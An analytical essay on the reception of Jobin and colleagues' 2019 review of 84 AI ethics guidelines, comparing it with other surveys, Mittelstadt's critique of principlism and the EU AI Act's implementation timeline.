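# The reception of Anna Jobin's 2019 review of AI ethics guidelines and the debate over principles and practice

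## What the 2019 review found and how it became a standard citation

An AI ethics guideline is a published document in which an organisation states principles for building or using artificial intelligence. Few such documents existed before 2016. Over the next three years companies, ministries, data protection authorities, professional societies and campaign groups wrote dozens of them. Google and the German software company SAP issued theirs in 2018, and a European Commission expert group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in 2019. Most of these texts call for AI that is fair, transparent and safe, but it was hard to tell how far those words meant the same thing from one text to another.

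Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, researchers at the Swiss technical university ETH Zurich, collected and compared 84 AI ethics guidelines. Their review, first titled *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in September 2019 as *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*. It reported that five principles recur in more than half of the documents, but that the issuers differ on what those principles mean and how to put them into practice.

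Scholars have cited the paper ever since in debating whether two organisations that both promise fairness have promised the same thing, and whether such promises change how anyone builds or uses AI. The review bears mostly on the first question, because Jobin and colleagues read documents and did not observe what organisations did.

### Finding and coding the documents

Lawyers call guidelines of this kind soft law. In *AI Ethics Guidelines*, a report for the Council of Europe, Ienca and Vayena (2020) define soft law instruments as normative documents that are persuasive but not legally binding, and that can influence decisions in practice much as binding rules do. Unlike statutes, these documents have no official place of publication. A company may post its principles on a blog, and academic databases do not index them, so nobody had a complete list in 2019.

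Jobin and colleagues carried out a scoping review, a study that uses a stated search method to map what exists on a subject without grading its quality. They adapted their protocol from PRISMA, a reporting standard for systematic reviews, and piloted it before collecting data. They began with four web pages that listed links to guidelines. These yielded 68 sources, of which 30 met the criteria, and removing duplicates left 27. They then searched Google by keyword, in private browsing mode and logged out of personal accounts, so that their search histories would not affect the results. Finally, they followed the references in each document to find others, a method called citation chaining. They kept checking for new releases until 23 April 2019 and ended with 84 documents in five languages.

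Forty-two countries adopted the AI principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich economies, a month after the review's cut-off date, so the principles are not among its 84 documents.

The collection was also mixed. Private companies wrote 19 of the documents and government agencies wrote 18. Universities, intergovernmental bodies, non-profits and professional societies wrote most of the others, and most of the documents came from wealthy countries. Issuers addressed their own staff, members or immediate field in 24 documents and several groups in 27, and named no audience in 13. The list includes Google's principles, the OpenAI Charter, a report by a House of Lords select committee and a long research paper on malicious uses of AI. The review counted each of these as one document in its totals, although Ryan and Stahl (2021), who re-examined nearly the whole collection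 in *Artificial intelligence ethics guidelines for developers and users*, reported lengths from one page to more than 266.

To compare such different texts, the team coded them, tagging passages with labels in order to group and count themes. The coding was inductive, meaning that the labels came from the texts rather than from a ready-made list. Two reviewers worked independently to limit the influence of any one reader's judgement. The team attached 3,457 codes, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles and fell into eleven groups.

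| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Codes in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | transparency, explainability, explicability, understandability, interpretability, communication, disclosure, showing |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | justice, fairness, equality, equity; (non-)bias, (non-)discrimination; diversity, plurality, inclusion; accessibility, access and distribution; challenge, redress, remedy, reversibility; consistency |
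| Non-maleficence | 60 | non-maleficence, security, safety, harm, protection, precaution, prevention, bodily or mental integrity, non-subversion |
| Responsibility | 60 | responsibility, accountability, liability, acting with integrity |
| Privacy | 47 | privacy, personal or private information |
| Beneficence | 41 | benefits, beneficence, well-being, peace, social good, common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | freedom, autonomy, consent, choice, self-determination, liberty, empowerment |
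| Trust | 28 | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | sustainability, environment, energy, resources |
| Dignity | 13 | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | solidarity, social security, cohesion |

No principle appears in all 84 documents, and even transparency, the most common, is missing from eleven. Jobin and colleagues described an "emerging convergence" on the five most common principles, each of which appears in more than half of the documents, or at least 43. Privacy, the fifth, appears in 47. Beneficence, the principle of doing good, appears in 41, so it would have been the sixth to pass the halfway mark if two more of the 84 documents had included a passage on benefits or well-being.

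Some groups are also much broader than others. Non-maleficence, a term from medical ethics for not doing harm, covers computer security as well as bodily safety. Justice and fairness includes sixteen codes, ranging from bias in data to the right to challenge a decision, while dignity has only one. A passage is more likely to fit a broad group than a narrow one, so part of the ranking probably comes from the grouping itself. The totals record only whether a document mentions a principle, so a passing mention of accountability counts as much as a chapter on it.

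### The four divergences

In the same sentence of the abstract, Jobin and her co-authors report both the convergence and "substantive divergence" in how issuers interpret the principles, why they think them important, which issues, domains or actors they apply them to, and how they want them implemented.

Transparency, the most frequent principle, varies in all four ways. Some issuers take it to mean that people should be able to explain or interpret the system, while others mean communication by the organisation behind it. Most want transparency because it helps to reduce harm and improve AI, but some appeal to legal requirements, some to public trust, and a few to democratic participation. Depending on the document, it applies to the use of data, automated decisions, interaction between people and machines, or the purpose for which an organisation runs the system.

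The guidelines differ most on implementation. Many issuers want developers and deployers of AI to disclose more, but they list different things: its use, the source code, the data, the evidence for using it, its limitations, the relevant laws, who is responsible, the money invested in it and its possible impact. Data protection offices and non-profits are the main advocates of audits, while technical solutions are proposed mostly by the private sector. Other proposals include oversight bodies, dialogue with the public and protection for whistleblowers.

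A bank that scores loan applications by algorithm could publish the source code, write to each applicant in plain language, or open its records to an outside auditor. Each of these follows from some guideline's account of transparency, and all three would count the same in the table, even though each gives a rejected applicant something different.

Some recommendations also conflict with each other. For example, Jobin and her coauthors note that calls for larger and more diverse datasets to reduce bias are hard to reconcile with calls to give individuals more control over their data. They add that it remains unclear which principles should take priority, how to resolve conflicts between them, who should enforce ethical oversight, and how researchers and institutions can comply. The review's counts therefore support the claim that the five themes recur, with the reservations above, but Jobin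 and her coauthors expressly deny that the issuers agree on what to do about them.

### How others have used it

Scinapse, an academic search index, listed 1,967 citations for *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* in a copy of its entry stored on 14 December 2025. Other indexes will give different totals, because each counts only the citing works it holds. Such records also sometimes contain errors. The Scinapse entry, for example, names Jobin and Vayena as authors but omits Ienca. Still, few papers on AI policy have close to two thousand citations on any index, and new papers continue to cite the review. Two examples from 2026 are *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI*, whose bibliography also covers the ethics of translators, and *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks, and the Implementation Chasms*, which also lists titles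 such as *The uselessness of AI ethics* among its references.

The simplest use of the review as a citation is for its count of guidelines. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that AI development lacks the professional institutions that make principles work in medicine, and opens with a tally of guidelines. The first preprint, of 16 June 2019, gave the figure as "at least 63" initiatives, taken from an inventory kept by the organisation AlgorithmWatch. Later versions give 84, from the review. Mittelstadt's argument did not depend on the difference. But 84 is the number of guidelines in one collection on one day in April 2019, and is a poor estimate of how many existed then, let alone now.

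Other researchers reused the review's categories. Ryan and Stahl wanted to find out what practical guidance the guidelines offered developers and users of AI. They compared their own collection with the review's, in which they counted 82 sets of guidelines, and added nine that it lacked, including the OECD principles, for a total of 91. Then, for each code under the review's eleven principles, they wrote out what the guidelines recommend. Under explainability, for instance, the guidelines advise organisations to document how their AI makes certain decisions and to be able to reproduce those decisions for an audit.

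Ryan and Stahl praise the review's "robust categorisation" but call its contribution "merely descriptive", because Jobin and colleagues map the guidelines without discussing their normative content. The criticism is fair, but it partly applies to Ryan and Stahl's own paper. They say they are mapping other people's recommendations, not endorsing them, and they leave open whether the recommendations are consistent or philosophically justified. Their paper does give much more detail than the 2019 table about what "justice and fairness" would require of a developer.

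Ienca and Vayena, two of the review's authors, used it in their June 2020 report for the AI committee of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that then had 47 member states. They took the 2019 list as one of four starting points, searched again in February 2020, this time left out intergovernmental bodies, and arrived at 116 documents. Transparency appeared in 101 of them, justice and fairness in 97, non-maleficence in 84, responsibility in 79 and privacy in 74. Beneficence appeared in 58, exactly half, and so again narrowly missed a majority.

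The shares are close to those of 2019. Transparency is at 87 per cent in both collections, and solidarity is last in both, at 7 per cent in the earlier one and 9 per cent in the later one. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the later collection drew on the earlier one and the researchers sorted their codes into the existing eleven categories. A team that started from scratch with its own categories could have provided a real test. The same caution applies to Ryan and Stahl, who took their eleven headings from the review.

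In their report, Ienca and Vayena treat the five common principles from the 2019 review as priority areas for oversight and possible binding law. Because the review found that issuers of guidelines disagree sharply over how to interpret and implement these principles, Ienca and Vayena expect binding rules to be contested too. They ask policymakers to clarify the terms and leave room for democratic deliberation. They warn that soft law is no substitute for mandatory rules, and point out that some of those rules already exist. The EU's data protection regulation and the US Fair Credit Reporting Act both impose duties of transparency, yet guidelines typically invoke transparency without linking it to any such law. Much of the discussion repeats the 2019 paper almost word for word, but one new sentence, "the international community does not agree on what constitutes ethical AI", is blunter than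 anything in the original.

Many readers seem to have taken from the review its finding that guidelines converge on five principles, but not its finding that they diverge on how to put them into practice. Three papers from 2025 and 2026 illustrate how the review is now cited, though three out of some two thousand are too few to establish a pattern. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025), on assessing how trustworthy an AI system is, cites the review for its 84 documents and the global convergence on five principles. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), on which principles users in different cultures prefer, lists several surveys of guidelines and relies on this one, but it cites Mittelstadt and others for the complaint that guidelines have done little to change the design of AI systems. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) comes closest to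 reporting both findings. It describes the eleven principles and the convergence on five, then says the documents did not converge on how to put any principle into operation, but it credits Mittelstadt with that diagnosis.

So two of the three cite the review for the agreement and Mittelstadt for the problems with it. This habit goes back at least to Ryan and Stahl, who submitted their paper three months after the review came out. They open by citing Jobin and colleagues for "a large degree of convergence" and Mittelstadt for the criticism that principles are not enough. They could have cited the review for a good part of that criticism as well.

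## The view that the guidelines share a real core

Readers who cite the 2019 review for agreement on five principles can point to other comparisons with similar results. Several teams sorted AI ethics guidelines into their own categories, and the larger comparisons all have fairness, transparency, accountability, safety and privacy at the top. If different teams find the same subjects, the agreement is unlikely to be a product of one team's labels, and lawmakers and engineers can build on those subjects.

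### The evidence for a shared core

In *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020), an interview from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, Fjeld recalled hearing of new AI principles "every other day" in early 2018. The documents shared a vocabulary, but Fjeld asked, "how similar was it really?" Fjeld wanted a yardstick that would show both the common ground and the outliers.

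In *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, published by the centre in January 2020, Fjeld, Achten and colleagues compared 36 documents. They chose prominent declarations about how people should develop, use and govern AI in general, and did not try to collect every one. The issuers varied, and included governments, companies, professional bodies and campaign groups. Fjeld and colleagues identified 47 principles in these texts and grouped them into eight themes.

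| Theme | Share of the 36 documents | Some of the principles in it |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and non-discrimination | 100% | prevention of bias, representative data, inclusive design |
| Privacy | 97% | consent, control over the use of data, right to erasure |
| Accountability | 97% | impact assessments, audits, ability to appeal, remedy, environmental responsibility |
| Transparency and explainability | 94% | open-source data and algorithms, notice that one is dealing with an AI, regular reporting |
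| Safety and security | 81% | safety, security by design, predictability |
| Professional responsibility | 78% | accuracy, scientific integrity, attention to long-term effects |
| Human control of technology | 69% | human review of automated decisions, ability to opt out |
| Promotion of human values | 69% | human flourishing, access to technology, benefit to society |

Fjeld and her co-authors noticed that the more recent documents tended to cover all eight themes. They inferred that the people writing such documents were starting to agree on what to include, and suggested that the eight themes might be the "normative core" of governing AI by principles. Their suggestion concerns which themes the documents cover. At the level of the 47 principles, they report differences in interpretation as well as similarities, and in their abstract they still describe the global conversation as "fractured".

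They caution that a document that covers more themes is not necessarily better, since a text for one profession or one country may have good reason to leave some out. They also regard principles as a starting point for governance, with little force until they become part of laws, policies and professional routines.

Some 64 per cent of the documents in their data refer to human rights, which is also a reason to think that the core has some content. Privacy and non-discrimination already have a meaning in treaties and case law, though their exact limits are disputed, and an issuer who appeals to those rights adopts part of that meaning.

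Floridi and Cowls (2019) made a stronger claim from fewer documents. In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, they fitted all 47 principles from six sets under five headings. They chose sets that were recent, concerned AI's effect on society as a whole, and came from reputable organisations with at least national scope. These included the Montreal Declaration, the House of Lords report and the Asilomar AI Principles, which grew out of a 2017 conference.

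Four of the headings are the standard principles of medical ethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. The fifth, explicability, covers both how a system works and who is responsible for the way it works. Floridi and Cowls argue that the other four depend on it. Without some understanding of a system, people cannot tell whether it is doing good or harm, or judge which decisions to hand over to it. They also need to know whom to hold to account if it treats someone unjustly.

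They count 27 of 30 possible matches between a document and a principle. They call the overlap "impressive and reassuring", but warn that the meaning of each principle is contested and that similar terms often stand for different things. For instance, they find it unclear whether the principle of non-maleficence in these documents is meant to restrain the developers or the technology.

The largest of these comparisons, *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022) by Corrêa and colleagues, covers 200 documents and identifies at least 17 recurring principles. Some of its categories are broad, such as one that combines beneficence and non-maleficence. Others cover subjects that had no category of their own in the 2019 review, such as children's rights, labour rights and intellectual property.

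Floridi and Cowls fear a "market for principles" in which organisations choose whichever set suits them. An accepted common list makes this kind of picking harder, because a company that leaves out accountability has to explain the omission. They also want the list to serve as a framework for laws, technical standards and industry-specific rules.

To some extent this had already happened. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) had based twenty recommendations to the European Commission on the same five principles, which came from a comparison of documents. Floridi and Cowls say that the Commission's expert group then largely adopted the framework in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, and that those guidelines influenced the OECD principles, an agreement between governments.

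### How far the counts agree

The three larger comparisons can be set side by side, as long as one remembers that the categories match only roughly.

| Subject | Jobin and colleagues, 84 documents | Fjeld and colleagues, 36 documents | *Worldwide AI Ethics*, 200 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 87% | 94% | 83% |
| Justice or fairness | 81% | 100% | 76% |
| Non-maleficence, or safety and security | 71% | 81% | 78% |
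| Responsibility or accountability | 71% | 97% | 67% |
| Privacy | 56% | 97% | 69% |

These five subjects are the most common in each of the three reviews. Thilo Hagendorff's comparison of 22 guidelines also found privacy, fairness and accountability in most of them. This agreement is the best evidence for a core, because the teams defined their categories differently and still found the same leading subjects.

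The share of documents that mention each principle is much less stable between reviews, and privacy varies the most. It appears in just over half of the documents in Jobin's review but in 35 of Fjeld's 36. A sceptic could cite the first figure to say that issuers are divided over whether privacy belongs in AI ethics at all, but by the second figure its inclusion is close to universal.

One likely cause is the choice of documents. Fjeld's team wanted prominent, general statements of principle, which tend to cover all the familiar topics. The review accepted any institutional document that took an ethical stance on AI, so it included texts with a narrower purpose, such as a Finnish ministry's paper on AI and employment and a German ministry's report on automated driving. An author writing about jobs can easily leave out privacy without opposing it.

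Grouping probably matters as well. Fjeld's privacy theme includes consent and people's control over their data, whereas the review counted consent under freedom and autonomy. A guideline that asked companies to get consent before using someone's records, without calling this privacy, could therefore count towards privacy in one study and autonomy in the other. Someone would have to code the same documents under both schemes to find out how much of the gap comes from selection and how much from grouping.

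The number of shared principles depends on how reviewers group them. Jobin and colleagues put bias, access and redress together under justice and fairness, which they found in 68 documents. Fjeld's team put appeal and remedy under accountability, and access to technology under the promotion of human values. If, for example, 40 of the 68 documents had discussed bias, 30 access and 25 redress, none of the three would have reached the 43 documents needed for a majority when counted as a separate principle. Justice would then have been missing from the list of shared principles, even though the guidelines were the same.

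Merging categories can increase the apparent agreement on a principle. Floridi and Cowls count dignity and sustainability as parts of beneficence, whereas the review gave each its own category. Beneficence narrowly missed a majority in the review. Under Floridi and Cowls's grouping, it would reach one if at least two of the documents that mention dignity or sustainability do not also mention benefits or well-being.

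It means little that the review and Floridi and Cowls both arrived at five principles, since only justice and non-maleficence are on both lists by name. Floridi and Cowls treat privacy as a kind of non-maleficence and put transparency and accountability under explicability. They also include autonomy, which appeared in well under half of the guidelines in the review. Headings as broad as "do good" and "do no harm" would cover almost any well-intended principle, so the fact that their five headings cover all 47 principles is also weaker evidence of a shared core than it seems.

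A defender of the core can give up the number five and the percentages and still argue that nearly every general statement on AI ethics deals with unfair treatment, hidden workings, unclear responsibility, unsafe systems and the misuse of personal data. I would call that a shared agenda, and the counts support it well.

These findings support the view less well if they are treated as independent confirmations. The review's 84 documents include all six that Floridi and Cowls used, as well as the AI4People framework and the European expert group's guidelines. Floridi, Cowls and Effy Vayena, one of the review's three authors, helped write the AI4People framework. Floridi also chaired AI4People and was a member of the European expert group, as the 2019 article discloses. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, but they mean that some of the documents agree because their authors worked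 together or read each other's drafts.

Borrowing between guidelines undermines the claim that separate groups thought about AI and reached the same conclusions. But it is no objection to the weaker claim that many organisations now accept a common list, since technical standards and legal terms usually spread in the same way.

### How global the agreement is

Borrowing is a greater concern when most of the authors come from the same few places. Of the 84 documents in the review, 21 came from the United States and 13 from the United Kingdom, together 40 per cent. EU institutions and other member states supplied another 19, and Japan four. India, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates had one each, and China had none. African and South American countries were represented only through international organisations.

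Jobin and colleagues saw this as a "power imbalance" in the international debate. They wrote that richer countries were shaping the debate and risked neglecting local knowledge, cultural pluralism and global fairness. They thought worldwide consensus might be desirable, but not "at the cost of obliterating cultural and moral pluralism", and suggested that people from different regions might need a formal way to deliberate over their disagreements.

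Some of the imbalance may come from the search. The team used English keywords and accepted only documents in English, French, German, Italian and Greek. A guideline available only in Chinese, Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese could not have been included, and the team acknowledges that language may have skewed the collection towards English texts. The absence of South American guidelines from the 84 is therefore poor evidence that none existed.

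*Worldwide AI Ethics* is a later and larger review by Corrêa and colleagues, who also read Spanish and Portuguese. Most of its 200 documents still come from North America and Europe. South America, Africa and Oceania together supply less than five per cent, and Brazil accounts for three documents. Language evidently does not fully explain the shortage of South American documents, although a team that starts from existing inventories will also inherit their gaps. Corrêa and colleagues found that the leading principles differ somewhat from region to region, and that issuers define the same principle in different ways. With so few documents from the southern continents, their figures show little about what people there would put first.

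Floridi and Cowls had the narrowest sample, since all six of their documents came from Western liberal democracies or from initiatives with a global scope. They acknowledge that their framework would benefit from other perspectives, and single out China. They also write that ethics "is not the preserve of a single continent or culture" and reject the idea that it could be a European speciality in a race with America and China.

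Fjeld's collection supports the idea of a global core somewhat better. It is small, but it includes Chinese documents, such as the Beijing AI Principles of 2019, and texts from India and Latin America. Fairness appears in every document and privacy in nearly all, so these themes are at least not confined to Western issuers. The percentages don't show whether a Chinese industry body and a European regulator would protect the same things under the heading of privacy.

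Stronger evidence of worldwide acceptance came in November 2021, when the 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. They included nearly every country in Africa and South America, but not the United States, which had left the organisation. The text contains all five of the review's common principles, along with sustainability, which few of the earlier documents had mentioned. A count like the one from 2019 would include the Recommendation as a single document, but through it governments that had published no guideline of their own endorsed much the same list. Because the text was negotiated, it shows only what they were willing to sign, which may differ from what each would have written.

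## The view that shared principles hide disagreement

Mittelstadt, an ethicist at the Oxford Internet Institute, argued in November 2019 that organisations had signed the same AI ethics principles while expecting different things from them. Medicine has institutions that turn its principles into rules and penalise people who break them, but AI development has few of these. On his account, agreement on principles therefore settles little about what anyone should build.

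### Principlism and what AI development lacks

Principlism is an approach from medical ethics in which practitioners reason from a few general principles, specifying and balancing them case by case. Specifying a principle means working out what it requires in a particular setting. For example, respect for autonomy becomes a rule that surgeons must get informed consent. Balancing principles means deciding which should give way when they conflict, as when a patient refuses a treatment that would save their life.

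The approach grew partly out of the scandal over the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis for decades. Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, and the Belmont Report of 1978 then set out basic principles for research on people. As Mittelstadt points out, doctors rarely reason from such principles directly. They mostly follow hospital policies and precedents that others worked out with the principles in mind. The approach also has critics within medical ethics, such as the philosophers Clouser and Gert, who complained in 1990 that its principles are at best a checklist of issues worth remembering.

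Mittelstadt first compares aims. Doctors disagree about what health is, but they and their patients both want the patient to get better. Doctors also have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. A company that sells software for criminal sentencing or insurance has no equivalent of the patient. Its managers answer to shareholders, and the people the software scores may never deal with the company.

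Hospitals have budgets too, and private firms develop many new treatments. Mittelstadt argues that strict regulation stops these financial pressures from overriding patients' interests, whereas the laws that apply to AI, such as data protection law, cover only some of the risks. People affected by AI therefore have to rely on developers' consciences or on companies' fear of bad publicity, which lasts only while the public is paying attention.

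Medicine also has a long history of learning from its failures. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, covered professional conduct and a paternalistic duty to do patients good, while its modern code is far more detailed and gives more weight to patients' own choices. The two main associations for computing professionals, the IEEE and the ACM, also have codes, but Mittelstadt finds them short and theoretical. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *Principles are no guarantee of ethical AI, says Oxford ethicist* (2019), a press release about the paper, Mittelstadt said that AI developers lack "centuries of open and transparent data and case studies". They may find it hard to build such a record because they come from many disciplines, work in large teams and often never see the effects of their decisions, and because it is hard to trace a failure to one person.

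Medicine and AI development also differ in their methods for putting principles into practice. Ethics committees, licensing boards and peer review help doctors settle what a principle requires. Technology designers have methods for bringing values into their work, such as value-sensitive design, in which they consult the people a product will affect. But Mittelstadt notes that researchers had tried these methods mainly in universities, and that the methods introduce values into the design process without ensuring that the product reflects them. They also take time and money, which a company under commercial pressure may not want to spend.

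Researchers have since proposed methods for AI. *From AI ethics principles to practices* (Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas, 2024) describes one for defence, in which an independent ethics board, drawn from several groups with a stake in the outcome, interprets agreed principles and derives criteria for each system. This answers who should interpret the principles, but whether it meets Mittelstadt's demand for a proven method depends on how such boards perform when a defence ministry wants a system they would reject.

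The last gap is accountability. A negligent doctor can lose their licence to practise, and an injured patient can sue. The IEEE or the ACM can expel a member, but that person can keep writing software, because most countries do not require a licence for it. Mittelstadt adds that codes of ethics seem to affect conduct only where organisations build them into their culture and enforce them.

### Why agreement on a principle does not justify a rule

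Fairness and dignity are what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, concepts whose meaning people can reasonably dispute without end. The dispute can stay out of sight as long as nobody has to apply the concept. Once someone does, the reasoning needs a second premise:

1. AI systems should be fair.
2. In hiring, fairness requires X.
3. Hiring software should therefore follow a rule that secures X.

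Nearly every issuer of guidelines accepts the first line, but the rule also depends on the second, which few have discussed. Mittelstadt concludes that widespread agreement helps justify a principle but does not justify the norms and technical requirements that people derive from it, so people have to defend each step separately.

Suppose two companies sell software for sorting job applications, and both promise fairness. The first takes fairness to mean that ethnicity must play no part in the process, so its engineers never collect ethnicity data. The second takes it to mean that qualified applicants should have the same chance whatever group they belong to, so its engineers record ethnicity to check that they do.

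Suppose that 1,000 qualified people apply for jobs, 500 from each of two ethnic groups, and the software wrongly rejects 50 people from one group and 150 from the other. The second company's engineers see error rates of 10 and 30 per cent, and change the scoring until the rates are about equal. The first company's engineers, with the same results, see only that the software rejected 200 qualified people, or 20 per cent. They cannot find the difference between the groups without breaking their own rule, and they would regard a correction based on ethnicity as unfair in itself.

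Both companies are using the word "fairness" legitimately, and each could find support in published guidelines. But a company cannot measure bias with data it refuses to collect, and universal support for fairness gives no reason to prefer one rule to the other.

Mittelstadt's claim that consensus has "little bearing" on the justification of particular requirements is a little too strong. Both companies would have to condemn software that deliberately marked down one group, so the shared principle excludes some rules, even though it gives no way to choose between the rest. Consensus can justify a ban on the worst conduct, but it helps much less with the decisions that conscientious developers find difficult.

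Mittelstadt ends with five recommendations:

1. Those who issue principles should define how they expect them to have an effect, with binding and visible accountability and regular review.
2. Companies should open real systems to researchers, so that principles can develop from cases as well as from general statements.
3. Governments should consider licensing the developers of high-risk AI, perhaps starting with systems such as facial recognition for the police.
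4. AI ethics should examine organisations and their business models as well as the behaviour of individual professionals.
5. Developers should treat ethics as a continuing process, and should not expect technical fixes to settle old political questions.

### What the 2019 review contributes to the argument

Mittelstadt takes the count of guidelines from the review, but cites the AI4People framework by Floridi and colleagues for the claim that AI principles resemble those of medicine. The review gives that claim less support, since beneficence and autonomy, two of the four medical principles, each appeared in fewer than half of the guidelines. This does little to weaken Mittelstadt's argument. If AI principles are less like those of medicine than Floridi and colleagues thought, they lose some of the credibility they gain from the comparison, and AI development still lacks the institutions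 that medicine has.

The review's detailed findings support Mittelstadt's view more than its totals do. Jobin and colleagues report that guidelines often mention responsibility and accountability but rarely define them. Guidelines that go into detail name different parties as responsible, including developers, designers, institutions and "industry". They also differ on whether an AI system could be accountable in the way a person is, or whether only humans can be.

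The guidelines also leave dignity undefined, except that one specifies that humans have it and robots do not. Beneficence is hardly clearer, as companies tend to emphasise benefits to customers, while other issuers want AI to benefit humanity, "all sentient creatures" or the planet. Some guidelines describe public trust in AI as indispensable, while one warns against too much trust.

Two issuers who leave dignity undefined may well have the same idea of it, so a missing definition does not prove that they disagree. The differing lists of responsible parties are better evidence of disagreement, because someone harmed by an AI system would need to know where to complain. Some of these differences may come from the intended audience, though, since an author writing for designers will naturally stress what designers should do.

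Conflicts between recommendations are harder to dismiss. Besides the tension between larger datasets and personal control over data, Jobin and colleagues describe a conflict over harm. Some guidelines call for avoiding harm regardless of the benefits, while others allow some harm as long as someone weighs the risks against the benefits. The review's table lists both positions under non-maleficence, but their supporters would disagree over whether to release a diagnostic tool that occasionally misleads doctors and saves many more patients than it injures. Jobin and colleagues add that how the risks and benefits balance also depends on whose well-being counts.

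In January 2021 *Nature Machine Intelligence*, which had published both papers, asked some of its authors to look back on their work. In *AI reflections in 2020*, Jobin described the convergence as "apparent" and on the surface. The review's abstract had called it "emerging". Jobin wrote that the work had shown that "the devil is in the details". A promise of "human-centered AI" means little unless someone specifies who will define it, put it into effect, measure it and control it.

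Mittelstadt, in the same feature, called common principles a good start but wrote that "consensus is hollow in practice". As an example of poor balancing, Mittelstadt argued that the debate over Covid-19 contact-tracing apps gave privacy absolute priority before anyone had found the right balance with public health. Others would reply that privacy deserved that priority, but their reply tends to support the point that shared principles hide disagreement.

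Jobin and Mittelstadt describe the problem similarly but differ more on what to do about it. Jobin warned that details should not distract from the question of who gets to define the ethics of AI, and hoped that people affected by AI systems would gain more power over decisions. Mittelstadt proposed audits, certification and public explanations of how each organisation defines fairness and how it arrived at that definition. In the hiring example, Mittelstadt's proposal would make both companies publish and defend their rules, while Jobin's would also give job applicants a say in choosing between those rules.

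### Replies to the argument

Elizabeth Seger's *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022) is a direct reply. Seger agrees that principles are hard to translate into rules and that regulation is necessary, but thinks critics overlook that principles also serve to shape the culture of a profession.

Seger's main example is the doctor's duty to get consent. Before the modern principles of medical ethics, many doctors assumed that they knew best. A doctor who still thinks so will do the minimum that the consent rules require and cut corners where possible. One who respects patients' autonomy will make sure that the patient understands the options. The same rule therefore works better with the second doctor. Values also guide people in situations that no rule covers, such as emergencies. Seger expects something similar in AI, where developers used to thinking about inclusion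 and explanation would design a diagnostic system differently from colleagues who think only about efficiency. For this purpose, the number of principles and their exact definitions matter little, provided that developers keep discussing them.

This is a good reason not to discard principles, but it does not answer much of Mittelstadt's case. Seger argues that doctors who ignore a central principle risk rejection by their profession. AI developers belong to no comparable profession, which is one of the gaps Mittelstadt identified. Seger could answer that repeating the principles helps to create such a community, but the paper does not measure whether that is happening among developers. A change of culture also does not settle what a principle requires, since the staff of both companies in the hiring example could care deeply about fairness and still build incompatible systems.

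Another reply is that vague principles are useful because they leave room for local judgement. Fairness may require the same test for everyone when marking exams but treating the sickest first in a hospital, so a single precise definition would be wrong for one of them. Ienca and Vayena want to leave room for democratic deliberation, which depends on some of this openness.

Mittelstadt partly grants this, writing that ambiguity at best "allows for context-sensitive specification" and at worst masks disagreement of principle. Which one happens depends on whether the rules differ because the settings differ. Schools and hospitals can follow separate rules without conflict, but the two companies in the hiring example want different rules for the same job applicants, so local conditions do not explain the difference. Mittelstadt does not expect such disagreements to disappear, and even welcomes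 them as a sign that people are taking ethics seriously, but objects to treating a shared vocabulary as if it had resolved them and to leaving each developer to settle them alone.

### The accountability gap in December 2026

In 2019 Mittelstadt thought stronger legal accountability was unlikely in the near term, but wrote that the principles-based approach could be called a success if AI ethics led to a unified body of regulation with clear fiduciary duties towards users and the people whose data AI systems process. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the EU published the final law in July 2024.

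In *Recital 27* of the EU AI Act, part of its preamble, lawmakers restate seven "non-binding ethical principles" from the expert group's 2019 guidelines, including human oversight, transparency, fairness and accountability. They want developers to apply these where possible and encourage companies, researchers and standards bodies to use them for codes of conduct and voluntary standards. The principles have therefore remained soft law. The enforceable duties are in the Act's articles, which the EU's institutions took three years to agree on.

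Some of those duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, gives the current timetable.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | the first bans, on practices such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | most of the remaining rules, with enforcement |
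| 2 December 2026 | bans on AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | duties for listed high-risk uses, such as sorting CVs and scoring credit |
| 2 August 2028 | duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The last two dates were originally 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. Lawmakers postponed them in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), mainly because technical standards and national oversight bodies were not ready. According to the European Parliament, the standards organisations had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management. This fits Mittelstadt's view that translating principles into practice is the hard part, though slow committees and technical difficulty may explain the delay just as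 well as a dispute over values. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) instead thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendment mostly gave the EU more time.

The same amendment deals with one of the conflicts that the 2019 review described. Its Article 4a allows companies to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data would not be enough, and they must restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The second company in the hiring example can therefore collect what it needs, within these limits. The article does not specify how large a difference between groups is acceptable, so part of the argument over fairness remains.

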